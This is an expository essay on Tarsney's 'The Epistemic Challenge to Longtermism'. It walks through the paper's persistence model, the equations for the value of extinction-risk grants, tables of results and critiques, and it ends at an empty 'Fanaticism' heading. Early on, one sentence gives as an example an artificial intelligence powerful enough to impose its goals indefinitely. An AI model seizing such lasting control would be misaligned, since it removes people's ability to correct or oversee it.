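# Christian Tarsney's "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" and its model of persistence

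## The question the paper asks and the assumptions it makes

Longtermism is the view that present choices matter mainly because of their possible effects on the very distant future. Its advocates include the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. A philanthropist who accepts it may fund work against human extinction ahead of work against malaria. The obvious objection is that nobody can foresee what a grant made this year will have changed in a million years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) expresses this objection in quantitative terms and asks whether it defeats longtermism. He developed the argument at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

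The case for longtermism starts from how large the future could be. If humanity never leaves Earth, it could last some 500 million years before a brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life. If it does leave, even at a small fraction of the speed of light, its descendants could draw on the resources of very many stars. In a June 2019 talk with the same title as the paper, Tarsney cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the energy within reach could support $10^{54}$ years of digitally simulated human life. If that figure has a 1% chance of being right, it contributes $10^{52}$ expected life-years. Cutting the risk of extinction by $10^{-20}$, a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, would then be worth about $10^{32}$ life-years, far more than any public health programme could deliver.

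That sum assumes that reducing the risk today makes a difference for the whole period. But our ability to predict the future, and therefore to steer it, declines the further ahead we look, while the stakes grow. Tarsney asks which changes faster. He finds a pessimistic answer in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), where Moore argues that no one who weighs consequences rationally would act on a forecast reaching beyond a few centuries.

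Tarsney defines longtermism as the view that in most choices people face today, or at least most of the important ones, what a person ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects of her actions on the far future. He leaves most of these terms vague and gives a precise meaning only to "far future", which is everything more than 1,000 years from now. The "ought" depends on epistemic probabilities, meaning those that a person's evidence supports given her actual capacity to reason from it. A being with unlimited computing power might foresee a great deal from the same evidence, but that wouldn't help a grant-maker who lacks such power.

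### Reasons to doubt long-range prediction

Longtermism needs predictions of how the far future will differ, in ways that matter, depending on what a person does. Some other predictions about the far future are easy. In a draft of October 2019, Tarsney points out that the universe will certainly contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but nobody can change that. Someone who shines a laser pointer at the sky can predict an effect of her own action a billion years out, but the effect doesn't matter to anyone. Some photons will be crossing a patch of empty space that they would otherwise have missed.

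Tarsney gives four reasons for pessimism about predicting the far future. First, experts have a poor record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that political and economic forecasters did little better than chance in some contexts. Second, in the few studies that compare short forecasts with long ones, accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Those studies cover years, and the decline is presumably greater over millennia. The third reason is theoretical. In some complex systems, tiny differences in starting conditions grow into very large ones, and if societies behave like that in the respects that matter, no measurement of the present will be exact enough to predict their far future. Fourth, there are hardly any historical examples of people successfully predicting even a few centuries ahead, though the founders of family fortunes and dynasties may be an exception.

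It is unclear how much this evidence establishes. Tarsney says he knows of no data set of forecasts reaching beyond a century, and even shorter-range forecasts are hard to assess. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 survey by Luke Muehlhauser for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that old forecasts were too vague to score, mostly lacked probabilities, and had no baseline to show whether they had been difficult. Muehlhauser also checked Tetlock's 2005 results, which people often cite for the claim that expert accuracy declines toward chance within five years. Accuracy did decline toward chance, but by less than the claim had led him to expect.

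Better evidence was published after Tarsney finished his paper. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, whose borders would change. The score was the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always saying 50% gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists also clearly beat a rule that applied the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, expertise made no difference, and error grew about two and a half times as fast per year as it did on nuclear weapons.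 The samples are small, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a fair chance. Still, how fast accuracy declines seems to depend heavily on the subject, and nobody has grounds for extending either curve from 25 years to 1,000. The same exercise included 100-year forecasts of nuclear war, which come due in 2097.

There is also a way to avoid needing very long forecasts. In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, a talk to an audience of effective altruists, Tarsney (2019) describes "lock-in" events, which people can influence beforehand but which then set the world on a course that is very hard to alter. His standard example is the emergence of an artificial intelligence powerful enough to impose its goals indefinitely. If such an event is 50 years away, a person who wants to affect the distant future needs 50 years of foresight and some reason to think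 the result will last. Most of "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" is about the second requirement.

### Generous ethics, grudging facts

Many objections to longtermism don't concern prediction, such as the objection that adding happy people to the world doesn't make it better. To set these aside, Tarsney grants three assumptions that he jointly calls expectational utilitarianism. The first is that rational people assign precise probabilities to whatever bears on their decisions, within limits set by their evidence. The second is that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it. The third is that the right choice is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Tarsney calls someone who accepts all three assumptions but still rejects longtermism an "empirical sceptic".

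On matters of fact, by contrast, Tarsney chooses inputs unfavourable to longtermism. If the case for longtermism holds even with these inputs, the worry about prediction fails, at least in the version he tests, for anyone who shares the ethical assumptions. A negative result would have been less informative, because milder inputs might have reversed it. A positive result also does little to persuade people who reject precise probabilities or the maximising of expected value. Tarsney expects longtermism to be harder to defend in some other frameworks, since the case for it may rest partly on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

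Tarsney admits that his figure for the speed of space settlement, a tenth of the speed of light, is less cautious than his other inputs. He also assumes that the dispute is not about harmful side effects, and so that a longtermist grant does good if it has any effect. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion that MichaelA (2021) opened with *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, a reader called MichaelStJules objected that when the probability of success is as small as in the paper, the chance of accidental harm could easily exceed it. This objection seems fair, and low estimates elsewhere in the model do not answer it, because it concerns the sign of the effect and not its size.

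### Making a difference that lasts

The paper concentrates on one family of plans, which Tarsney calls persistent-difference strategies. Suppose a group campaigns for a constitutional amendment to protect the independence of a country's judges. Let $S$ stand for having that protection and $\neg S$ (the complement of $S$) for lacking it. The campaigners think $S$ better than $\neg S$. They try to bring $S$ about where $\neg S$ would have held, and they hope the country will then stay in $S$ when it would otherwise have stayed in $\neg S$. The expected value of the campaign depends on four factors:

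- Importance: how much better it is, at any given time, for the country to have protected judges than not.
- Tractability: how far the campaign can raise the probability that the protection is in force at some future time.
- Persistence: how long the protection lasts once it exists, or equivalently how low the yearly chance of losing it is.
- Complement persistence: how long the country would have gone without the protection if nobody had campaigned.

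The fourth is easy to overlook. If the amendment would stand for 300 years, but the country would have adopted one anyway after 30, then the campaign has added only 30 years of better courts. Either repeal or that later adoption would end the difference the campaign made. Tarsney calls both kinds of event exogenous nullifying events.

Preventing human extinction also fits this description, with $S$ as the existence of an intelligent civilisation. Tarsney uses this case for his numbers, mainly because it is the easiest to quantify.

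Some longtermist plans, such as speeding up progress, fall outside the definition. If a campaign brought every future legal reform forward by ten years, the country would be better off at each later date than it would have been, but no lasting state would separate the two histories. The definition also leaves out changes to something that follows a random walk. Suppose the quality of a society's values moves up or down one step each period with equal probability. Someone who lifts it from +2 to +3 raises its expected position by one step at every later time, so the effect on expected value never fades, even though the society may leave +3 at once and never return.

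Tarsney sets these plans aside because longtermism survives if even one kind of strategy does. That reasoning is sound, but it also means that longtermism would not have been refuted if persistent-difference strategies had failed his test, since longtermists could still have turned to the others.

### Too little power or too little knowledge

A sceptic about the amendment might think that no wording would hold, because later governments would get round it within a few decades whatever the drafters did. Or the sceptic might think that some wording would hold for a very long time, but that nobody can tell which. Tarsney calls the general form of the first complaint the control challenge and that of the second the epistemic challenge. To separate them, he imagines a person who knows all objective chances. For every action open to her, she knows exactly how probable each result is, but not which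 one will happen. If the control challenge is right, even she could do little to improve the expected value of the far future. If the epistemic challenge is right, she might do a great deal, while people with ordinary evidence cannot.

Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible. He imagines a person with an ordinary human body and no special resources who can compare every sequence of actions she is able to perform, including writing every book she is able to write. One of those books gives precise instructions to key people and institutions. It also contains new theorems, scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that turn out correct, so that they will believe the instructions. Tarsney finds it hard to believe that no such strategy would have a lasting good effect. Given the size of the future, longtermism would then almost certainly be true for her. She differs from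 everyone else only in what she knows, so if longtermism is false for everyone else, the reason is their ignorance.

The claim about lasting effects is the weak point. If societies drift back to their old condition within a few centuries whatever anyone does, the effects of even the best possible book will last only that long. Tarsney has no proof against this and relies on the number of strategies open to such a person, which does make it unlikely that they all fail.

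Tarsney's models cannot settle the matter, because they contain a single set of probabilities that can be interpreted either way. If the amendment faces a 1% chance of repeal each year, that could be an objective chance that no further knowledge would lower, or it could reflect ignorance about which wording would hold. The expected value is the same in both cases. Tarsney reads the probabilities as epistemic and concludes that a result favourable to longtermism would refute both challenges, while an unfavourable one would leave open which challenge was correct.

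The first half of this is a little too strong. An expected value based on evidence averages over what the objective chances might be. It can be high because of a small credence that lasting change is possible, even if lasting change is in fact impossible and the control challenge is therefore true. This hardly matters in practice, since people have to rank their options on the evidence they have, but it does affect the value of getting better evidence.

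### Why persistence

Within the epistemic challenge, Tarsney focuses further on persistence scepticism, the view that longtermist estimates go wrong mainly by overrating persistence or complement persistence. A persistence sceptic can accept that some differences last. A corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years, and would not have been there otherwise, but its presence doesn't matter. In his talk to effective altruists, Tarsney suggests, as an idea he hasn't worked out, that there is a connection between a difference lasting and its being unimportant. Initials carved in a remote rock survive because nobody has a motive to remove them, whereas an independent judiciary matters to many people, some of whom want to get rid of it.

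Tarsney has two reasons for the choice. The first is that naive estimates of the value of preventing extinction exceed any near-term benefit by many orders of magnitude, and few things could shrink them enough to reverse the comparison. Failures of persistence could, because a constant yearly chance of failure works like a discount rate. At 1% a year, the chance that the amendment still stands after 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000, and after 10,000 years it is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. Plausible pessimism about importance or tractability seldom reduces the estimates as much.

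The second reason is that doubt about whether improvements last counts against longtermist projects in particular. If altruists generally fail to change the world, or if the changes they want generally do less good than they expect, then short-term projects such as clinics and longtermist projects such as constitutions are both worth less, and the comparison between them doesn't change.

This second reason applies only to general pessimism. Someone could hold that vitamin supplements demonstrably save lives but that nobody can tell whether a given grant lowers the risk of extinction at all. This doubt about tractability counts against only the grant. Tarsney responds by using a very low estimate of what the grant achieves, though he admits giving only a minimal argument for it.

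### From talk to journal article

The worry about persistence had another name at first. In the October 2019 draft Tarsney set out a "Pessimistic Thesis". Let $S_t$ mean that the world is in some valuable state at time $t$, and let $O_1$ and $O_2$ be two options open to someone today. According to the thesis, the gap

$$|\Pr(S_t \mid O_1) - \Pr(S_t \mid O_2)|$$

shrinks as $t$ grows, and shrinks fast enough that most of the difference in expected value between the options lies in the near future. "Weak Attractors" was his label for the main route to that conclusion: the states that longtermists aim for do not hold the world in place for long. The 2020 version that MichaelA discussed still used it.

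By the April 2022 version, which the institute issued as working paper No. 3-2022, Tarsney had replaced it with the four factors and added falling accuracy over longer horizons to his three reasons for pessimism. He had also expanded the contrast between control and knowledge, with the book, from a footnote into a section, and had become more confident in the epistemic reading, which in 2019 he had called only "somewhat more plausible". In 2019 the near-term alternative was cash transfers to very poor people, worth 3,000 years of healthy life per million dollars. In the working paper, according to Elliott Thornley's *Summary*, it was public health programmes worth 10,000. The journal *Synthese* published *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* in 2023.

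## How the two models work and what they show

Tarsney tests persistence scepticism on a single choice. A philanthropic organisation has a million dollars to grant. It can fund public health programmes in poor countries (option N, for "neartermist") or research on the risk of pandemics from new pathogens, in the hope of preventing human extinction (option L).

The value of N comes from outside the models. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, estimated that saving a life with vitamin A supplements costs about 3,000 dollars, so a million dollars saves about 333 lives. Tarsney counts each life saved as 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year lived in full health, so N is worth 10,000 QALYs. He uses this amount as his unit of value and calls it a valon, or V. L has a higher expected value than N if it is worth more than 1 V.

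Both models start at t = 0, in about the year 3022, and exclude any benefits L has in the 1,000 years before then. L's only effect in the models is to raise by a small amount, p, the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists somewhere within reach of Earth at that date. The models estimate the value of that increase.

### Events that cancel the effect

Suppose a civilisation exists in 3022 if the organisation makes the grant, and humanity has died out by then if it doesn't. As with the judges' amendment, the grant produces value only while the two histories differ.

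In a negative exogenous nullifying event (ENE), a later catastrophe, such as a self-destructive war or a lethal pathogen, destroys the civilisation the grant saved and leaves both histories empty. In a positive ENE, a new intelligent species evolves on the empty Earth, or settlers arrive from elsewhere in the universe, so both histories contain a civilisation. As Thornley notes, the grant stops accruing value at the first ENE of either kind. If a catastrophe comes first and a new civilisation arises later, it arises in both histories and so adds nothing to the grant's value.

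"Exogenous" here means only that ENEs are equally likely whether the organisation chooses L or N. The word is slightly misleading, since a civilisation can bring a war on itself.

Let r be the expected number of ENEs per year, counting both kinds. Tarsney takes r to be constant, which is a debatable simplification. To find the chance that no ENE has happened by time t, divide the t years into short intervals of length Δ. The chance of getting through one interval is about 1 − rΔ, and there are t/Δ intervals, so the chance of getting through all of them is

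$$(1 - r\Delta)^{t/\Delta} \;\to\; e^{-rt} \quad \text{as } \Delta \to 0.$$

If r is $10^{-4}$, or one ENE per 10,000 years on average, the chance of no ENE is 37% over 10,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 over 100,000 years.

This differs from the chance that a civilisation exists at time t, which may be much higher. A civilisation that would have existed anyway adds nothing to the value of the grant.

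### The equations

In the cubic growth model, humanity's descendants settle other stars and spread in all directions at a constant speed. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and total welfare grows with the number of stars inside it:

$$EV(L) = p\int_0^{t_f}\big[v_e + v_s\,n\big(s(t-t_l)\big)\big]\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

The square bracket contains the yearly value of having a civilisation. Earth contributes $v_e$ and each settled star contributes $v_s$. Settlement begins at $t_l$ and advances at speed $s$, and $n(x)$ is the number of stars within $x$ light years of Earth. The integral stops at $t_f$, when the universe can no longer support life. Stars are much denser inside the Milky Way than outside it, so $n$ has two parts:

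$$n(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{4}{3}\pi x^3 d_g & 0\le x\le 130{,}000\\[4pt]\tfrac{4}{3}\pi\big[x^3 d_s+(130{,}000)^3(d_g-d_s)\big] & x\ge 130{,}000\end{cases}$$

Before settlement begins, $n$ is zero.

In the steady state model, humanity never settles other stars and its yearly value stays level. Dropping the star term leaves

$$EV(L) = p\,v_e\int_0^{t_f}e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{p\,v_e\,(1-e^{-rt_f})}{r}.$$

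Exponential decay eventually outweighs cubic growth, however small r is. The expected value of L would therefore be finite even if the universe could support life for ever.

### The inputs

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Rise in the probability that a civilisation exists at t = 0 | $2\times10^{-14}$ | The grant's share of humanity's labour |
| $v_e$ | Yearly value on Earth | $6\times10^5$ V | 6 billion QALYs, about today's level |
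| $v_s$ | Yearly value per settled star | $3\times10^4$ V | 300 million people per average star |
| $s$ | Speed of settlement | 0.1 light years per year | Well below proposed speeds for probes |
| $t_l$ | Start of settlement | 0 | A guess with little effect on the result |
| $d_g$ | Stars per cubic light year, Milky Way | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ | 200 billion stars within 130,000 light years |
| $d_s$ | The same, in the surrounding Virgo Supercluster | $2.9\times10^{-10}$ | 200 trillion stars within 55 million light years |
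| $t_f$ | End date, cubic growth | $10^{14}$ years | The last stars burn out |
| $t_f$ | End date, steady state | $5\times10^8$ years | A brighter Sun makes Earth uninhabitable |

The most pessimistic of these is p. Tarsney asks how far humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years if everyone worked on nothing else throughout, and takes one percentage point as a safe minimum. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year would work $10^{13}$ hours a year, or $10^{16}$ over the millennium. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, who together work 20,000 hours, or $2\times10^{-12}$ of the total. If every hour contributes equally, the million dollars raises the chance of survival by that fraction of one percentage point, so p is $2\times10^{-14}$.

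Hours of work probably don't contribute equally. The first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the billionth, and work done 500 years from now cannot prevent a catastrophe 400 years from now. Tarsney thinks these considerations would justify raising p by several orders of magnitude, but he leaves it unchanged. For comparison, he cites figures on biosecurity spending that Millett and Snyder-Beattie published in 2017, which imply a p between $6.4\times10^{-14}$ and $8\times10^{-10}$. Also in 2017, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that 100 billion dollars could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies a p of $10^{-7}$.

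Tarsney calls the figure of 300 million people per star "more than a little arbitrary". Most stars are red dwarfs, and many may have no planet much like Earth. He also considers a vastly higher figure, for stars surrounded by computers that run simulated minds. The star densities are better known, but he spreads the Milky Way's stars evenly through a sphere, although the galaxy is a flat disc. His formula therefore puts only about 92 stars within 100 light years of Earth, far fewer than there are. This counts against L, but he also makes an assumption in L's favour, that each star yields its full value as soon as settlers reach it, with no time needed to build anything.

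Tarsney calculates the value of L for many values of r instead of estimating r, and leaves readers to judge which values are realistic. He argues that r is below $10^{-2}$ per year, because even the most pessimistic published view he knows of, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that humanity will not survive the century, works out at 0.0069 per year. For positive ENEs alone, he assumes an upper limit of $10^{-6}$. He sets no lower limit, because plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude, and he sees no clear reason to exclude an r of $10^{-20}$.

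### One case worked by hand

Take r = $10^{-4}$. Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light need 1.3 million years to cover 130,000 light years. The chance that no ENE has happened by then is $e^{-130}$, which is effectively zero, so only the Milky Way's density matters and the integral can run to infinity. Since $\int_0^\infty t^3e^{-rt}\,dt = 6/r^4$, the cubic growth equation becomes

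$$EV(L)\approx p\left[\frac{v_e}{r}+\frac{8\pi\,d_g\,v_s\,s^3}{r^4}\right].$$

The Earth term is $2\times10^{-14}\times 6\times10^5/10^{-4}$, or 0.00012 V. For the star term, $8\pi\times2.2\times10^{-5}\times3\times10^4\times0.1^3$ is about 0.0166, and dividing this by $r^4 = 10^{-16}$ and multiplying by p gives 3.32 V. L is therefore worth a little over three times as much as N, and nearly all of its value comes from other stars.

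To find the r at which L and N are equal, ignore the tiny Earth term and set the rest to 1 V:

$$r = (8\pi\,p\,d_g\,v_s\,s^3)^{1/4} = (3.32\times10^{-16})^{1/4}\approx 1.35\times10^{-4}.$$

That is about one ENE every 7,400 years. In the steady state model, L and N are equal when r is about $p\,v_e$, or $1.2\times10^{-8}$, which is one ENE every 83 million years. The end date hardly affects this threshold, because the factor $1-e^{-rt_f}$ is 0.998 at that value of r.

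### Results for a range of r

| r per year | L in the cubic growth model | 99% of that value arrives within | L in the steady state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $1.23\times10^{-6}$ V | 542 years | $1.2\times10^{-6}$ V |
| $10^{-3}$ | $3.44\times10^{-4}$ V | 10,000 years | $1.2\times10^{-5}$ V |
| $10^{-4}$ | 3.32 V | 100,000 years | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ V |
| $10^{-5}$ | $3.32\times10^{4}$ V | 1 million years | $1.2\times10^{-3}$ V |
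| $10^{-6}$ | $4.74\times10^{7}$ V | 5.6 million years | 0.012 V |
| $10^{-7}$ | $1.15\times10^{9}$ V | 58 million years | 0.12 V |
| $10^{-8}$ | $4.49\times10^{11}$ V | 1 billion years | 1.19 V |

These are the figures in Tarsney's accepted manuscript, except in the cubic growth columns for r = $10^{-7}$. He reports $1.45\times10^9$ V and 83 million years there, but the lower numbers shown here follow from his inputs.

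Tarsney regards the cubic threshold as "on the high end of plausible long-term values" of r, so L is probably worth more than N. But he reports that most estimates of present-day risk imply at least $10^{-4}$ a year. At a 2008 workshop on catastrophic risks, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, or roughly 0.2% a year. If that risk continued through the far future, L would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of N. The case for L in this model therefore depends on the far future being much safer than those participants thought the present is.

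The steady state threshold is much harder to meet. Tarsney thinks the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may exceed $1.2\times10^{-8}$ by itself, without counting wars or plagues. Humans evolved from small mammals in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. One case is weak evidence, particularly since nobody would be here to discuss it if humans had not evolved, but it makes a typical wait of more than 83 million years for another such species hard to take for granted.

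As r falls, the value of L in the cubic growth model rises unevenly. When r is above about 0.003, most of the value comes from Earth, and a tenfold fall in r raises the value about tenfold. Below that, most of it comes from settling other stars, and a tenfold fall in r raises the value up to ten thousandfold because of the $r^4$ in the formula. The rise slows between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$, since by then settlers have probably filled the Milky Way and the space beyond it has far fewer stars. The rise speeds up again once the wider supercluster contributes most of the value.

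At r = $10^{-5}$, where L does very well, its yearly contribution peaks after 300,000 years, and 99% of the total arrives within about a million. Tarsney therefore suggests that people should perhaps be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions. By the same equation, L matches N after about 17,000 years of settlement, when the settlers have travelled 1,700 light years. A funder who accepts r = $10^{-5}$ can therefore prefer L without any view about what happens in a million years.

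### Changing the other inputs

Tarsney gives few results for other inputs, so most of the figures below come from putting different numbers into his equations rather than from his paper.

Suppose N were ten times as good, so that L had to be worth 10 V. The cubic threshold would fall only by a factor of $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8, to $7.6\times10^{-5}$. A tenfold error in p or in the population per star would move it by the same factor. In the steady state model, L would be worth less than N at every value of r, because even with no ENEs it is worth only $p\,v_e\,t_f$, which is 6 V. Tarsney says that changing N by one or two orders of magnitude would not much affect his main conclusions. That is true of the cubic model, but not of the steady state model with these inputs.

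A benchmark that good is plausible. In the 2019 draft, Tarsney reports that GiveWell rated deworming 19.3 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Using his figure for cash transfers, deworming would yield about 58,000 QALYs per million dollars, close to L's maximum of 60,000 in the steady state. That maximum assumes that humanity dies out when Earth becomes uninhabitable. If people moved to Mars or the outer moons and lasted five billion years, L could be worth up to 60 V, and it would beat a tenfold better N at any r below about $1.2\times10^{-9}$.

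Raising p has a much larger effect. With Todd's $10^{-7}$, Earth alone gives L a value of $(0.06/r)V$ in the steady state, for any r large enough that the end date doesn't matter. L then beats N whenever r is below 0.06, which covers every value that Tarsney considers plausible, even without space settlement. He also calculates that if p were only $10^{-10}$ but the Solar System supported 100 times as much value as today, L would beat N in the steady state at any r below 0.006.

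But a high p also makes the far future less important to the argument. If the grant lowered the risk of extinction this century by $10^{-7}$, a hundred years of human life at today's level would be worth 6 V, six times the value of N. In the 2019 draft, Tarsney concedes that if L were better than N because of its near-future effects, this would be "at best a limited vindication of longtermism". Someone who accepts Todd's estimate therefore has a strong reason to fund L that hardly depends on longtermism.

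Speed is cubed in the formula, so it matters more than population. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the cubic threshold falls to $2.4\times10^{-5}$. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, 0.000057 of the speed of light, it is about $5\times10^{-7}$. That is still about 40 times the steady state threshold, so even extremely slow settlement helps L. Tarsney finds that starting settlement 500 years later lowers the threshold only slightly, from 0.000135 to 0.000133.

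None of these inputs affects L as much as r does. Doubling r from $10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$ cuts L from 3.32 V to about 0.2 V, and nobody knows r to within even a factor of a thousand. Setting r to zero gives about $2\times10^{34}$ V. The accepted manuscript has $10^{57}$, which its own inputs do not produce. Tarsney warns against taking the r = 0 result seriously, since the model leaves out the expansion of the universe and overstates how many stars lie beyond the supercluster.

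### The 2019 and 2023 figures

The thresholds were more favourable to L in the October 2019 draft, at $1.82\times10^{-4}$ for cubic growth and about $4\times10^{-8}$ for the steady state, because Tarsney was comparing L with cash transfers worth 3,000 QALYs. This made a valon smaller, so the same future contained more valons. Earth's 6 billion QALYs a year came to $2\times10^6$ V, and each star's 300 million to $10^5$ V. Replacing cash with vitamin A made N 3.3 times as good, which lowered the steady state threshold by a factor of 3.3 and the cubic one by the fourth root of 3.3, about 1.35.

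The maximum value of L in the steady state fell much further, from 200 V to 6 V. Besides changing the benchmark, Tarsney had brought the end date forward from five billion years to 500 million. He did this to be cautious, though he still thought it implausible that a civilisation could last 500 million years and then die out because it hadn't moved to another part of the Solar System.

Tarsney also corrected an arithmetical error in the 2019 draft, which gives the Virgo Supercluster 200 trillion stars but uses ten times that number to calculate its density. The correction affects L only when r is very small, where L is much larger than N anyway. The accepted manuscript still contains one figure based on the old density. Its text gives L as $4.39\times10^{12}$ V at r = $10^{-8}$, while its table gives the corrected $4.49\times10^{11}$ V.

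## Uncertainty about the inputs and reliance on tiny probabilities

Nobody knows r precisely enough to determine the value of L. Tarsney thinks it would be a mistake to rely on a single best guess for r, because the expected value of L is an average over all the values r might have, and one favourable possibility can account for nearly all of it.

Suppose a funder is sure that humanity will settle other stars, and thinks r is equally likely to be $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-5}$. She should average the values of L at these two rates. L is worth almost nothing at $10^{-3}$ and 33,200 V at $10^{-5}$, so its expected value is 16,600 V. If she averaged the rates first, she would get only 3.3 V using their geometric mean, $10^{-4}$, or 0.005 V using their arithmetic mean, about $5\times10^{-4}$.

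### Minimum credences

Ideally, Tarsney would give every uncertain input a full probability distribution. He decides against it because the answer would depend mostly on the extreme ends of the distributions, where he has no data. Instead, he asks how little credence (degree of belief) a person could give to certain favourable assumptions without being overconfident. He suggests four minimums, all on the condition that humanity survives the next 1,000 years:

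- $10^{-3}$ that humanity's descendants settle other stars.
- $10^{-3}$ that r is $10^{-6}$ per year or lower, given settlement.
- $10^{-2}$ that they spread at 0.8 of the speed of light or faster, given settlement.
- $10^{-6}$ that an average settled star yields at least $10^{20}$ V a year, given settlement.

The last of these is the "Dyson Spheres" scenario. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy, which in this case powers computers running simulated minds with happy lives. Tarsney uses Bostrom's estimate that an average star could support $10^{25}$ such lives at a time, compared with the 300 million people per star assumed so far. Since 1 V is 10,000 QALYs, these lives should produce $10^{21}$ V a year. Tarsney's figure of $10^{20}$ is ten times too low, and the error counts against L.

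Each minimum credence implies a minimum value for L. Settlement combined with a low r has a credence of at least $10^{-3}\times10^{-3}$, and the cubic growth model gives L a value of $4.74\times10^7$ V when r is $10^{-6}$. Multiplying them gives

$$10^{-6}\times4.74\times10^{7}\ \text{V}=47.4\ \text{V}.$$

Tarsney assigns the remaining probability to an Earthbound future with r at $10^{-3}$, which adds only about 0.00001 V. The other combinations work the same way:

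| Favourable assumptions, besides settlement | Minimum credence | Minimum value of L |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{-3}$ | $1.23\times10^{-5}$ V |
| Low r | $10^{-6}$ | 47.4 V |
| High speed | $10^{-5}$ | $1.38\times10^{-5}$ V |
| Dyson spheres | $10^{-9}$ | 1,110 V |
| Low r, high speed | $10^{-8}$ | 48.02 V |
| Low r, Dyson spheres | $10^{-12}$ | $1.58\times10^{11}$ V |
| High speed, Dyson spheres | $10^{-11}$ | 6,760 V |
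| All three | $10^{-14}$ | $1.6\times10^{11}$ V |

Tarsney treats the assumptions as independent. If favourable values tend to go together, as he thinks likely, L is worth more.

High speed contributes very little. Almost all of the final $1.6\times10^{11}$ V comes from combining a low r with Dyson spheres, to which Tarsney gives a credence of one in a trillion. The 47.4 V is smaller but harder to dispute, because it doesn't depend on simulated minds or very fast travel. It also leaves some margin, since a credence of about $2\times10^{-8}$ in settlement with a low r would be enough for L to match N.

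Tarsney reports an objection from an anonymous referee, who might put the probability of Dyson spheres and of such high speeds as low as $10^{-1000}$, about the chance of correctly calling 3,300 coin tosses in a row. Tarsney considers this overconfident, since both seem technologically feasible and a future civilisation would have an intelligible motive for pursuing them, because more resources help with almost any goal. He admits that he can't prove the referee wrong and invites readers to recalculate with their own minimums. A reader who adopts the referee's figure has to give up the estimate of $1.6\times10^{11}$ V but can still accept the estimate of 47.4 V.

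### Why the discount rate falls over time

Uncertainty about r also changes how steeply the models discount the distant future. Since only the first ENE matters for L, the relevant rate at any time t is the chance of an ENE in the next year, given that none has happened yet. If $q_i$ is the credence that the true rate is $r_i$, this is

$$\bar r(t)=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,r_i\,e^{-r_it}}{\sum_i q_i\,e^{-r_it}}.$$

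For the funder split between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$, the expected rate starts at about $5\times10^{-4}$. It falls to $2.8\times10^{-4}$ after 1,000 years without an ENE, to $1.7\times10^{-5}$ after 5,000 years, and to barely above $10^{-5}$ by 10,000 years. The true rate is constant throughout, but if it were $10^{-3}$, an ENE would almost certainly have happened within 10,000 years, so its absence is strong evidence that the rate was low from the beginning.

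Over long periods, the lowest rate that a person takes seriously determines the discount. When r is $10^{-8}$, L is worth $4.49\times10^{11}$ V in the cubic growth model, so a credence of about $2\times10^{-12}$ in that combination of rate and model would make L as good as N.

### Futures that are worse than nothing

In the calculations with Dyson spheres, Tarsney counts futures in which stars yield at least $10^{20}$ V and futures in which humanity stays on Earth. He leaves out those in which humanity settles the stars but gets less value from them. The result is a true minimum only if the expected value of the omitted futures isn't negative. Tarsney states this assumption in a footnote and doesn't defend it.

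In a 2022 critique for the Red Team Challenge programme, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry argued that space settlement could do more harm than good. Settlers might take factory farming with them, or spread ecosystems in which wild animals mostly suffer. In the most extreme case, computers around each star might run minds in misery, with a value of $-10^{20}$ V per star a year. Friedman and colleagues calculate that the expected value turns negative if this case is more than $10^{-14}$ times as likely as ordinary settlement by happy people. With Tarsney's figure of $3\times10^4$ V for an ordinary star, the threshold falls to $3\times10^{-16}$.

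They nevertheless concede that the assumption probably doesn't change the paper's outcome, since they think the good extreme probably outweighs the bad one. This concession depends on the difference between a, the credence in happy Dyson spheres, and b, the credence in equally large miserable ones. The expected yearly value of a star is about $(a-b)\times10^{20}$ V, and ordinary settlement hardly affects it. If a is $10^{-6}$ and b is $10^{-7}$, L keeps 90% of its value. If b is larger than a, preventing extinction does enormous expected harm.

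So Tarsney needs a maximum for b as well as a minimum for a, and he gives no maximum. Even the 47.4 V figure depends on one, because it assumes that the average value of a star is $3\times10^4$ V, and a very small excess of b over a would eliminate that value. Friedman and colleagues add that the possibility of such futures could strengthen the case for a different kind of longtermist work, aimed at preventing them.

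### Fanaticism

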